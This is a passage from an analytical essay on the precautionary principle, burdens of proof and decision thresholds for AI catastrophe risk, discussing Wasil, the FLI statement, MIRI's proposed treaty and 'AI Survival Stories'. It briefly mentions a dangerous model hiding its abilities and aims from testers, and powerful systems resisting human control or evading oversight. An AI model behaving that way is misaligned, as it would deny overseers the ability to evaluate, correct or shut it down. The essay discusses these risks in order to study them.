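One argument for the strong principle is that some mistakes are permanent. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when people are uncertain but expect to learn more, a choice they can reverse has extra value. Suppose that a project has an even chance of bringing a benefit worth 100 or a loss of 80, and that nobody can undo it. Building now is worth 10 on average. If a year of research would reveal the outcome, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 90, waiting is worth 45 on average, because the builder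 has an even chance of gaining 90 or dropping the project and losing nothing.

This argument works only if people learn something by waiting and can still build afterwards. For greenhouse gases, it supports acting soon, since the gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. Tyler Cowen would say it fails for AI, because China would build the technology during the delay and the United States would lose its chance to be first. Researchers can also learn only so much about very capable systems while nobody is building any.

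Some mistakes also prevent people from making any further choices. An insurer can absorb many small losses because other customers' premiums cover them, but pooling risk this way doesn't help when a single loss would end everything. If a civilisation undertakes 100 independent projects, each with a 1% chance of destroying it, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. A safety standard that seems strict for one project can therefore be far too lenient for a civilisation that keeps starting new ones.

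The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used this kind of concern to defend maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is absurd as a general rule, because it requires choosing an option worth either 7 or 6 over one worth either 15 or 5, however unlikely the 5 is. Gardiner therefore restricted it to cases in which people can't reliably estimate the probabilities, they care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

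Superintelligence seems to meet the conditions that the probabilities are unknown and some outcomes are unacceptable. People disagree about whether the threat is realistic. The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the potential gains, because a patient with an incurable disease may care a great deal about a technology that could cure it.

The argument about information is more practical, and Sachs has good evidence for it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. It also had to gather substantial evidence about a chemical's risks before it could order a test. Manufacturers had a reason not to study their own products, because bad results could help the agency or someone suing them. By 2011 there was basic toxicity data for only a few thousand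 of the 84,000 chemicals that had entered commerce, and the agency had restricted just five. In 1991 a court struck down its ban on most uses of asbestos, a known carcinogen.

European law reversed the incentive by requiring basic safety data for any chemical a company makes or imports in quantities of ten tonnes or more. A company without the data can't sell the chemical. Congress strengthened the American law in 2016, and the agency must now make a finding on each new chemical before it goes on sale. These cases suggest that the burden of proof affects how much evidence exists, as well as who wins when the evidence is insufficient. It could have the same effect in AI, where companies know far more than anyone else about their unreleased systems.

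The last argument is that the people who take the risk receive a much larger share of the benefits than of the possible harm. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern AI, compares AI companies with fossil fuel companies and with drug makers before regulation, which profited while the public bore much of the harm. He adds that when future risks are very uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a solution in time. He therefore wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about.

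A company's leaders would die in an extinction too, so they have some reason to be careful. But they would lose only their own lives and fortunes, while risking everyone's. People who warn of disaster can also gain funding or attention if they are believed, which is a reason to check their evidence too, though they aren't asking to expose anyone to the hazard.

### Whether the rule forbids every option

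Sunstein's main objection to the strong principle is that it "bans the very steps that it requires". Genetically modified crops may harm ecosystems, but banning them may leave people hungry. Drug trials protect patients from dangerous medicines, but other patients die while the trials continue. If every serious threat calls for precaution, the principle forbids both allowing the drug and delaying it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice the new danger and overlook those they already live with.

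Sachs replies that Sunstein chose an unusually extreme version to attack, one that demands regulation for any possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. He also points out that legislators deal with such conflicts all the time. Every US state requires doctors to have a licence, although this leaves fewer doctors for places that already have too few. Negotiators of a treaty on persistent pollutants banned the insecticide DDT but let countries keep using it against the mosquitoes that spread malaria. The United States has for decades required drug companies to prove their products safe, while developing the world's most profitable pharmaceutical industry.

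These examples show that legislators can choose a default, but they didn't derive it from the precautionary principle. States license doctors because legislators think untrained surgeons would do more harm than a shortage of trained ones. The negotiators exempted DDT because they thought malaria was worse than the pollution DDT would cause. The drug industry's success also doesn't show how many useful medicines the rules delayed or prevented. Sunstein is right that the principle can't settle a choice between two serious dangers. But once people have decided which danger to guard against, they can use it to determine who has to produce the evidence.

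The philosopher Daniel Steel tried to build this limit into the principle. In his version, a precautionary rule must not recommend against the precaution it calls for. Suppose a rule requires action against any scientifically plausible catastrophe. If it is plausible both that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe and that enforcing a ban on it would cause a war, the rule both requires and forbids the ban. Its supporters would have to demand stronger evidence of catastrophe until only one of the two dangers met the standard. People who disagree about AI will probably disagree about which danger that would be.

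Steel also gave a historical reason to lean towards caution. Governments often ignored early warnings about hazards such as asbestos, and the delays did lasting damage. He found that many supposed cases of excessive caution had led to no regulation at all, and most of the others to mild measures, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. This is good evidence that governments are biased towards delay when a product earns money now and its harms are uncertain or distant, but weaker evidence about technologies that frighten people from the start. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island injured nobody but helped to stall nuclear construction in the United States, which left the country burning more coal.

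Sachs would apply the strong principle only to serious risks that people haven't agreed to run and that the law could not remedy afterwards. The principle doesn't suit epidemics, which have no proponent who could prove them safe, or chainsaws and skydiving, where lawsuits and insurance work well enough. Extinction fits his criteria better than any chemical does, because no one would survive to seek compensation.

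### Asking AI companies for proof

Akash Wasil, who works on AI policy, applied the strong principle to AI in *Shifting the burden of proof*. He wanted companies to give evidence of safety to a government body, or to one the government had approved, as drug companies do. He had heard people argue instead that a company should be free to release an AI model if independent testers could find nothing wrong with it.

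Wasil doubts that the tests will ever be good enough to detect all or nearly all of the dangers. A dangerous model might also have reasons to hide its abilities and aims from its testers. A clean result would then be weak evidence of safety, like a clean result from the test that revealed a hazard only 5% of the time. Outside testers are also likely to have less money, expertise and access to the newest models than the companies do. Finally, he compares the possible permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity with the possible gain of having safe AI a few years or decades sooner.

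Nobody knows how to prove that a highly capable AI system is safe, so Wasil's rule would amount to a ban if a regulator applied it literally. If the regulator applied it loosely, compliance might have little to do with safety. Companies might submit enormous reports that only the largest of them could afford to prepare, or prove something narrow and irrelevant, such as that a model never uses certain offensive words.

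Defenders of the strong principle usually reply that it doesn't demand certainty. The builder has to prove safety only up to a certain threshold, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. This is a good reply for drugs and aircraft, where regulators know roughly what evidence would reach the threshold, but it doesn't help much with advanced AI. If there is no method for showing that a system is 99.9999% safe, and none for showing that it is 99% safe either, then no developer could meet even the lower standard.

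Wasil concedes that no one can yet say concretely what evidence would be enough. He suggests that a company might have to understand nearly all of how its model makes decisions, and he wants companies to develop the necessary tests. Until they can, he would err on the side of caution. He therefore largely accepts that his rule would act as a ban for now, and the important question is which systems it would cover. A ban on every new chatbot would be very hard to justify this way, since people have used chatbots for years without a catastrophe on the scale that worries him. It is easier to defend a ban on systems that could plausibly take control from their makers.

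The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only when scientists broadly agreed that developers could go ahead "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported their doing so. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's release on 22 October 2025, with early signatories including Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 71,000 people have now signed it.

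Even the people who signed the superintelligence statement describe it differently. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell as calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* describes it as a request not to build superintelligence until someone has made a strong case for doing so. These readings are compatible. American law also bans every new drug until its maker proves it safe and effective, but nobody calls that a ban on drugs, because companies regularly meet the conditions. People will call the superintelligence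 statement a ban as long as nobody can meet its conditions.

Of the statement's two conditions, scientific consensus is a standard of proof, and a demanding one because experts disagree so much about AI. The other condition, public support, concerns consent, so the statement would keep superintelligence illegal if the public didn't want it, even if every scientist considered it safe. In a US poll that the institute released at the same time, 64% of people said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether either condition had been met, though Sachs considers such a decision-maker essential to the strong principle.

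*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how a prohibition might work. The institute is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to be fatal. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its governing council. Members would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would check large collections of AI chips, and anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

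Several models had already passed the upper limit when Scher and colleagues wrote, and none was a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. This applies the strong principle, under which uncertainty about safety counts against the builder. They admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI and create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think that risk is smaller than under the present course. Sunstein's objection therefore applies to them, and to answer it they have to compare the agreement's risks with those of the present course.

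### Asking optimists how humanity survives

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reverses the burden of proof in argument but doesn't propose any regulation. The three philosophers noticed that when somebody describes how AI might destroy humanity, listeners tend to dismiss the story as speculative. So they ask the listeners for stories about how humanity survives, and argue that those are speculative too.

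They start from two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By destruction they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to control their own lives. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and they describe four main ways in which that could happen:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough. The difficulty is that AI has improved quickly, with enormous amounts of talent and money behind it, and millions of systems no cleverer than people might be dangerous enough.
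- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. This would require rival countries and companies to agree that the danger is real, give up large rewards and trust one another to do the same.
- **Alignment.** Powerful systems appear, but their goals don't lead them to destroy us. They needn't love humanity, and indifference might be enough. But they might still compete with people for resources, or resist attempts to control them.
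- **Oversight.** Some powerful systems would destroy us if they could, but people reliably detect them and switch them off. The people and tools involved will sometimes fail, and over a long enough period even rare failures add up.

Cappelen and colleagues treat these as four layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes are in different places. Humanity survives if any layer works, so the probability of doom is the probability that all four fail. To find it, we multiply the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has failed, and so on. If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, doom has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. They also worked out the result for several other imaginary people:

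| | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They conclude that anyone who isn't very confident in the survival stories should put the probability of doom at 5% or more. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will prevent extremely powerful AI. That leaves a 20% chance that it appears, so to keep your probability of doom below 5%, you must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will then save us.

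Cappelen and colleagues are asking about the next few thousand years, which makes survival harder than it would be over the next few decades. David Thorstad's reasons to expect slow progress might make a technical plateau plausible for this century, but they are little help in predicting the year 4000. The long period also matters for oversight, because a constant 0.1% chance of disaster each year adds up to about 63% over a thousand years. If people got better at controlling AI, so that the yearly risk halved every century, the total would never go above about 18%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that new abilities would keep appearing before anyone had learned to control them. That may be right, but it is a forecast about the distant future and needs as much support as the optimists' forecasts do.

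### Whether the sums shift the burden

The multiplication gives the same answer no matter who has to defend the numbers. A pessimist who gives each of the four layers a 50% chance of failing gets a 6.25% chance that all of them fail, and so does an optimist who gives each a 50% chance of working. Other writers who have listed what would have to go wrong for AI to cause a disaster could use the same four factors.

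The burden of proof matters when nobody can support a probability estimate. If we make optimists prove their survival stories and give every unproved story a probability of zero, doom is certain when they can't prove any. If we instead make pessimists prove that each layer would fail and give every unproved failure a probability of zero, a single unproved failure makes doom impossible. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the rule about unproved claims changes the answer by 100 percentage points. Both versions of the rule are arguments from ignorance. Cappelen and colleagues use neither, since even their pessimist gives each layer a 10% chance of working.

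Their framing can still influence the numbers people choose. The pessimist in the table gives doom 6,561 times the probability that the strong optimist does, but their probabilities of survival, about 34% and 99.99%, differ by a factor of less than three. The number of layers also matters. If someone thinks of a fifth way to survive and gives it a 50% chance, the moderate optimist's 6.25% falls to about 3.1%. If they then think of a new kind of disaster that the existing layers don't cover, the figure rises again.

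It is also easy to choose numbers that are too high for the later layers. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to make safe, and each layer works 90% of the time in the easy case and 10% in the hard case. Considered separately, every layer has a 50% chance of working, so we might expect a 6.25% chance that all four fail. But if the first layer fails, we are probably in the hard case, and the second layer's chance of working falls to 18%. The true probability of doom is about 33%. Cappelen and colleagues state the rule correctly, but a reader who fills in the table quickly could get this wrong.

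So the arithmetic doesn't shift the burden of proof, though the request for stories has a more modest use. Someone who confidently says that humanity will be fine needs to give reasons, and finding a flaw in one account of disaster doesn't provide them. But a person who doesn't know whether humanity will survive has nothing to prove. Likewise, pessimists can't establish that every layer will fail by showing that each one has difficulties.

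In a published reply, Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, welcomed the change in the burden of proof but thought the four layers were incomplete, because they work best against a sudden disaster that powerful agents cause deliberately. AI might instead weaken economies and institutions gradually, until a shock makes them collapse. She compared this to a financial crisis, in which banks slowly run down their reserves and nothing seems wrong until they all need cash at once. A technical plateau would not prevent such a collapse, because companies could cause it by spreading today's kinds of AI through enough of society.

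### When every step looks safe

Vredenburgh also raised a problem for the precautionary principle, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma. The principle applies when a choice carries enough risk of a very serious harm, but it doesn't specify what counts as one choice. Suppose a government forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each new AI model adds a 0.05% chance. The government would allow each model, but after 40 of them the total risk would be almost 2%. If it had considered all 40 models as a single project, it would have forbidden them.

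A government that notices the problem may still find no good place to stop, because the threshold is usually vague and one more model never seems to make the difference. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will look at the whole series of models, given how little attention they have paid to the long-term effects of climate change. She therefore agrees with Cappelen and colleagues that a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to produce a ban on powerful AI. But she objects to any plan that relies on an accident. If officials kept safety rules weak in the hope that an accident would persuade the public, they would be using its victims as a means of protecting everybody else.

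Environmental law has a partial solution. As Sachs describes, the operator of a new power station in the United States must show that its emissions won't push the surrounding air beyond a legal limit. Each station might be harmless by itself, but the limit applies to their combined pollution, so the regulator doesn't have to identify which station makes it harmful. Like a speed limit, the limit may be somewhat arbitrary, but people can still tell when they have broken it.

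A government could set a similar limit on the total risk from AI and require each company to show that its next model fits within what remains. This would answer Thoma's point in principle. But nobody can yet measure how much a new model adds to the risk of catastrophe the way engineers can measure the sulphur dioxide from a chimney. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that limits computing power instead, because inspectors can count chips. Computing power is a rough measure of danger, since researchers keep finding ways to build more capable systems with less of it. The agreement would therefore restrict some of that research as well.

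## The view that neither side has a burden, only probabilities and costs

The arithmetic in *AI Survival Stories* doesn't shift the burden of proof, but some people go further and think that nobody has a burden of proof about a new technology. Whoever decides needs to estimate the probability that the technology is dangerous, given the evidence so far, and how bad each possible mistake would be. The second estimate determines how high the probability must be before it makes sense to act. On this view, "the burden of proof is on you" is a vague way of reporting a low prior, a high threshold or both. "My prior is 5%, and here is why" would be more useful, because the other person can argue with it.

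The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford came close to this view in 2007. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) recounts their argument that burdens of proof belong in law and that scholars had applied the idea too hastily to ordinary argument. Two people discussing whether AI is dangerous may only want to improve their estimates. If one of them moves from 5% to 8%, the discussion has been useful even though nobody has won it. They need a threshold for how probable the danger must be only when someone has to decide whether to act.

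### A threshold for acting

The law professor John Kaplan worked out such a threshold for criminal trials in 1968, and Ligertwood, in *The Uncertainty of Proof*, goes through the derivation. Let p be the probability that the defendant is guilty, a the harm of convicting an innocent person, and b the harm of acquitting a guilty one. Convicting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and acquitting has an expected cost of p × b. Convicting is therefore the less costly choice when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, which rearranges to:

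p > a / (a + b)

If convicting the innocent is ten times as bad as acquitting the guilty, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court reasoned the same way in 1970, writing that the standard should reflect how much harm each kind of error does to society.

Suppose that allowing a dangerous new technology would cost 99 times as much as stopping a harmless one. Critics then need only show that the chance of danger is above 1% to justify stopping it. We could also say that the builder must show that the chance of safety is at least 99%. The first description seems to give critics a light burden and the second seems to give the builder a heavy one, but the same projects go ahead under both. This is the best argument that, once people have settled the costs, there is little left to decide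 about who bears the burden.

The lower the prior, the more evidence it takes to reach the threshold. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther 2026) proposes that a judge who needs to be 90% sure of guilt should start at 10%, to presume innocence. The evidence must then be 81 times more probable if the defendant is guilty than if not, compared with only 9 times for a judge who starts at 50%. Günther sets the threshold high because undeserved punishment is so bad, and sets the prior low for the same reason, which counts the stakes twice. That may be a sensible way to protect defendants, but it would be an odd way to estimate whether a machine will explode, since the chance of an explosion doesn't depend on how much we would regret banning the machine. Whately's earlier distinction between a presumption and a probability is useful here.

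Ligertwood objects that criminal courts don't follow Kaplan's formula. He imagines a man on trial for burglary after a spate of break-ins. The man has a bad record, no job and no family to support, so a jury might think that convicting him wrongly would do little harm, while acquitting him wrongly would do a great deal. The formula would then let the jury convict him on slight evidence. The law forbids this, because it keeps the criminal standard fixed whatever the consequences of a particular verdict. Ligertwood found more flexibility in Australian civil courts, where judges want stronger evidence before they find that someone committed fraud.

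A company can't rely on all of this objection, because halting a project isn't a punishment. But the objection does show how someone could misuse the formula by adjusting the costs until the available evidence is enough. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* recommend considering how repeated use of the procedure would affect the whole legal system. They also point out that a civil court has no neutral option. If it refuses damages because the evidence is too weak, the injured person bears the loss. Decisions about technology are similar in this respect, because a government that declines to restrict a dangerous project leaves the public with the risk.

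### Precautions that remove part of the danger

Few precautions remove a danger completely, and most of them cost something whether or not the danger is real. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would remove a share r of a loss L. Without it, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the total expected cost is C + p × (1 − r) × L. The precaution is worth taking when it saves more than it costs:

p > C / (r × L)

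If C is 1, r is 0.25 and L is 200, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. In the forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discussed, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 3% among AI experts. The threshold lies between the two groups' estimates.

This is Kaplan's formula in another form. Acting needlessly costs C, and failing to act when the danger is real costs r × L − C, the loss the precaution would have prevented minus the precaution's cost. Substituting these for a and b gives C / (r × L) again.

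Different precautions have different thresholds, as these invented figures show for a loss of 200:

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the loss removed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report dangerous behaviour | 0.02 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Independent testers must examine each system | 1 | 25% | 2% |
| Nobody may build the system | 20 | 80% | 12.5% |

Someone who puts the probability of danger at 5% should support reporting and testing but oppose the ban. If testing is already an option, the case for a ban is weaker than it appears from the table. Choosing the ban over testing costs an extra 19 and removes an extra 55% of the loss, so it is worthwhile only if that probability is above about 17%.

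The threshold depends on r as much as on L. If testing removed only 2.5% of the loss, its threshold would be 20%. If a restriction drove the work to more careless builders, r could be negative, and no probability of disaster would justify it. People who argue about AI publish many estimates of p and few of r, although they need both.

### An optimist and a pessimist

Suppose an optimist puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and a pessimist puts it at 20%. With a threshold of 2%, the pessimist wants the precaution and the optimist doesn't. Both then see evidence that is 10 times more probable if the danger is real than if it isn't. The optimist moves to about 1% and the pessimist to about 71%, and they still disagree about what to do.

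Each of them multiplied their odds by 10, so the pessimist's odds are still about 250 times the optimist's. Evidence that they interpret in the same way leaves this ratio unchanged, but it can bring them to the same decision. The optimist would accept the precaution after seeing evidence about 20 times more probable if the technology is dangerous than if it is safe, and the pessimist would give it up after seeing evidence about 12 times more probable if it is safe. In this sense, each does have a burden, which is to find evidence strong enough to change the other's decision.

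A government that respects both the optimist and the pessimist has to combine their estimates. The obvious method is to average the probabilities, which gives about 10%. It could instead take the geometric mean of the odds. The optimist's odds are 1 to 999 and the pessimist's are 1 to 4. The square root of 999 × 4 is about 63, so the combined odds are about 1 to 63, or 1.6%. The government should take the precaution under the first method but not under the second.

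*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) proves that when there are two estimates, these methods and simply multiplying the odds always agree on whether the combined probability is above 50%, so the choice between them would not matter in a civil court, where that is the threshold. They can disagree at any other threshold, and the thresholds for preventing catastrophes are usually far below 50%.

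### What each way of pooling assumes

Averaging is correct when each estimate describes a different possible situation and one of those situations holds. Tammet and colleagues give the example of a question about "Cambridge" that might mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, and a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other, its overall probability is 55%. The government might likewise think that either the optimist or the pessimist has the right model of how AI systems behave, and give each model a 50% chance.

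Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend geometric pooling for people who have the same information but interpret it differently. They point out that this method gives the same result whether the group combines its opinions before or after learning something new. With the evidence above, geometric pooling gives about 14% either way. Averaging gives 36% if the optimist and pessimist update first, but 53% if we average their opinions and then update.

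This apparently serious defect in averaging arises from updating the two estimates but not their weights. The evidence was more probable under the pessimist's model than under the optimist's, so it should also increase our confidence in the pessimist's model. If we update the weights too, the pessimist's weight rises from 50% to about 74%, and the average is 53% in both cases.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that very low estimates have a large effect on a geometric pool but little on an average. If the optimist lowers their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the average stays at about 10%, but the geometric result falls from 1.6% to 0.16%. A single estimate of zero can bring the geometric result to zero. This sensitivity is an advantage if the optimist knows something that the pessimist doesn't, but a serious weakness if the optimist is merely overconfident.

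Multiplying the odds works when people started from the same prior and then found independent evidence. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who each reach 90% from separate private information. The panel should be more than 90% sure, because it has more evidence than any one member. The shared prior has to be counted only once, so the result depends on that prior. If our optimist and pessimist both started at 1%, their combined estimate is about 2.4%, but if they both started at 5%, it is about 0.5%. AI experts have mostly read the same papers, so multiplying their odds would count much of the evidence twice.

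That leaves averaging and geometric pooling. The dispute over AI fits the descriptions of both, because people share most of the evidence but have different models of the world. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) recommends choosing a method according to the context and how people will score the forecasts. For a decision about losses, averaging seems more defensible, because if there is an even chance that the pessimist's model is right, the expected loss is halfway between the two models' predictions.

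But someone has to justify giving the two views equal weight. With averaging, the result passes 2% once the pessimist's weight reaches about 10%, whereas geometric pooling requires a weight of about 55%. Dietrich and List think averaging is justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of finding the truth. A pessimist shouldn't get half the weight merely for taking part.

### Equal chances for what nobody knows

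All of this needs a prior, and for a first case there may be little to base one on. An old solution is the principle of indifference, which holds that we should give possibilities equal probabilities if we have no reason to think one more likely than another. Scott Alexander used it when he gave a 50% probability to a statement he was completely uncertain about.

The answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, as Alexander himself showed with the alien missionaries. If we list two possibilities, that AI causes a catastrophe or that it doesn't, the principle gives a catastrophe a probability of 50%. If we list four, that AI stays weak, becomes powerful and obedient, becomes powerful and disobedient but harmless, or becomes powerful and destructive, the probability is 25%.

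The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose engineers know only that a new machine's average time between failures is somewhere from 1 to 100 years, and they want to know how likely it is to be under two years. If they treat every length of time as equally likely, the answer is about 1%. But they could also state the same information as a failure rate, which is between 0.01 and 1 failures a year. An average time under two years means a rate above 0.5, and if they treat every rate as equally likely, the answer is about 51%.

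Defenders of the decision-theoretic view can reply that nobody deciding about a real technology is this ignorant. Engineers usually know something about similar parts or materials and can base a prior on that. They can also try several ways of dividing up the possibilities and see whether the decision changes. If the threshold is 2%, the decision is the same whether the chance of a catastrophe is 25% or 50%, but it changes if the chance that the machine is unreliable is 1% rather than 51%. Enough evidence eventually outweighs any reasonable prior.

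The reply works least well for a first case, because evidence is scarce and the probability depends mostly on the prior. So the objection succeeds against anyone who claims to derive a prior from ignorance alone. But it doesn't favour either side, because someone who says the probability is close to zero until there is proof has also chosen a prior and needs a reason for it.

### Small probabilities of enormous losses

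Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as though God exists, because even the slightest chance of an infinite reward is worth any finite sacrifice. The formula for precautions seems to permit the same argument. If counting everyone who might ever live raises L from 200 to 200 million, the threshold for the testing precaution falls from 2% to 1 in 50 million. Hardly anyone could show that the risk from a radically new technology is lower than that, so every precaution would seem worthwhile.

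Sunstein's objection applies here too, because the precaution might itself cause a disaster. A ban on advanced AI could leave humanity without the means to stop a pandemic. If q is the chance that the precaution causes the same loss, it is worth taking only when:

(r × p − q) × L > C

When L is enormous, C hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether r × p is greater than q. Suppose that p is 1 in a million and r is 25%. The precaution then removes a risk of 1 in 4 million, and if it creates a risk of 1 in a million, it makes things worse. An enormous L therefore doesn't automatically favour caution, and nobody can estimate the two tiny numbers that have to be compared.

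Some people would put a limit on L, or ignore any probability below some cutoff. Both rules avoid Pascal's conclusion but create other problems. If L has a limit, a disaster that kills ten times as many people may count as no worse. A cutoff lets a builder divide a large risk into many small ones that are all ignored, much as a government could approve Vredenburgh's series of slightly dangerous models.

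Most warnings about AI don't depend on an enormous loss, though. At a probability of 3%, the testing precaution is worthwhile if the loss is more than about 130 times its cost, and at 0.38%, about 1,050 times. Homeowners buy insurance against fires that are less likely than that. Even at Dean Ball's improvised 0.01%, a loss equal to one year of the world's economic output, more than $100 trillion, would justify spending $2.5 billion on a precaution that removed a quarter of the risk. There may be no known precaution that would do this, but the calculation is ordinary. Pascal's problem arises for people who say that a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would justify a ban.

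### When the probability is a range

Many people would say they don't have a single probability for a disaster, and that any number between 0.1% and 20% seems reasonable. Philosophers call such a range an imprecise probability. The survey *Opinion Pooling* includes it among the ways of combining a group's opinions, since a group can keep its members' range of estimates instead of reducing it to one figure. Giving the range seems more honest than giving 10% or 1.6%, but the threshold of 2% lies inside it, so the formula gives no answer.

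A government could get a single probability from a range in several ways. It could use the lowest number and reject the precaution, so that the pessimists lose unless they can rule out the low estimates. It could use the highest number and accept the precaution, so that the builder loses unless it can rule out the high ones. These are the two burdens of proof from the earlier debate. Or it could use the middle of the range. Tammet and colleagues describe a version of this in evidence theory, which lets people assign some of their probability to "don't know". If someone gives 1% to danger, 89% to safety and 10% to "don't know", the probability of danger is between 1% and 11%. Splitting the "don't know" equally gives 6%, but this applies the principle of indifference again.

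A decision theorist may answer that the government can't avoid relying on a probability. If it rejects a precaution whose threshold is 2%, it is acting as though the probability were below 2%, even if it states only a range. That is true, but it doesn't help a government that is still deciding whether to take the precaution.

It is more useful to look for precautions whose thresholds lie outside the range. Anyone whose range is 0.1% to 20% should accept a reporting rule with a threshold of 0.05% and reject a ban with a threshold of 25%, and can do both without settling on a single probability. Disagreement is then limited to precautions with thresholds within the range. With a range this wide, those may include most of the precautions people care about.

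### Waiting for information

The same formula gives the value of waiting that Arrow and Fisher described. Suppose launching a new system would bring a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 200 if it is dangerous, the chance of danger is 3%, and nobody could undo the launch. Launching now is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 200 = 3.7 on average, so it is better than never launching.

Suppose the builder could spend a year on a test that detects the danger 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and that the delay reduces the gain from 10 to 9. Waiting and launching only after a clean result is worth about 8.1. If the test would detect the danger only 5% of the time, waiting is worth about 3.0, and the builder should launch now. The test has to detect the danger at least 16% of the time to justify the delay.

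Waiting is thus a precaution like any other. What people lose through the delay counts against it, and r is the chance that the delay reveals the danger before it is too late. Anyone who proposes a pause in AI development should therefore be able to explain what people would learn during it. If nobody studies the problem, or the pause ends before the results arrive, r is close to zero. Tyler Cowen objects that China would build the technology in the meantime, which amounts to claiming that r is small and the losses from delay are large. That could well be true of a pause in one country, which is a good reason to want one that includes China too.

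A restriction can also be hard to undo. Research teams disperse, and agencies rarely give up powers voluntarily. If a ban would be permanent in practice, waiting before imposing it also has some value. The argument supports whichever option people could later reverse, which is usually a temporary restriction when the alternative might cause extinction.

### Whether a default comes back

Sometimes the range still includes the threshold after all this work, waiting would teach us nothing more, and someone has to decide. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* discusses a relevant example from the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which one person wants an investor to put money into a property and another is against it. If the investor remains in doubt, the money stays where it is, so the person who wants the investment loses. Wigmore called this the risk of nonpersuasion.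 Nobody has to assign this risk, because it follows from what the investor does when unconvinced.

The same thing happens with new technologies, but the result depends on the institution. If a legislature has to pass a law to stop a project, the builder can go ahead when there is doubt, but if a regulator has to issue a licence first, the same doubt stops the builder. So when the probabilities can't settle the question, a default still does, and whoever designed the institution chose that default. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that a government shouldn't restrict people on the basis of estimates those people can reasonably reject. That argument is about legitimacy and doesn't depend on the size of the risk.

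Decision theory is still useful for choosing the default. People can usually judge with more confidence which mistake would be worse, and which they could correct later, than they can estimate p.

They should also ask who can get that evidence most cheaply. The formulas are for acting on evidence that somebody already has, and they leave out how the rule affects what people bother to find out, which mattered so much for American chemicals. A decision theorist who includes that effect among the costs may well recommend giving the builder a burden of proof after all, even with no opinion about whether the product is dangerous.

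## What can be inferred from a record without disaster

People have invented a great many things, and none of them has wiped out humanity. This record is the easiest evidence to obtain about the next invention. It can't be decisive, because every first disaster follows a record without one, though sceptics often treat it as if it were. It does have some weight, and statisticians have had ways of measuring that weight since the eighteenth century.

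### Zero disasters in 80 cases

Suppose a historian lists 80 major technologies, from gunpowder to gene editing, none of which caused human extinction. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such records. If something has happened s times in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is:

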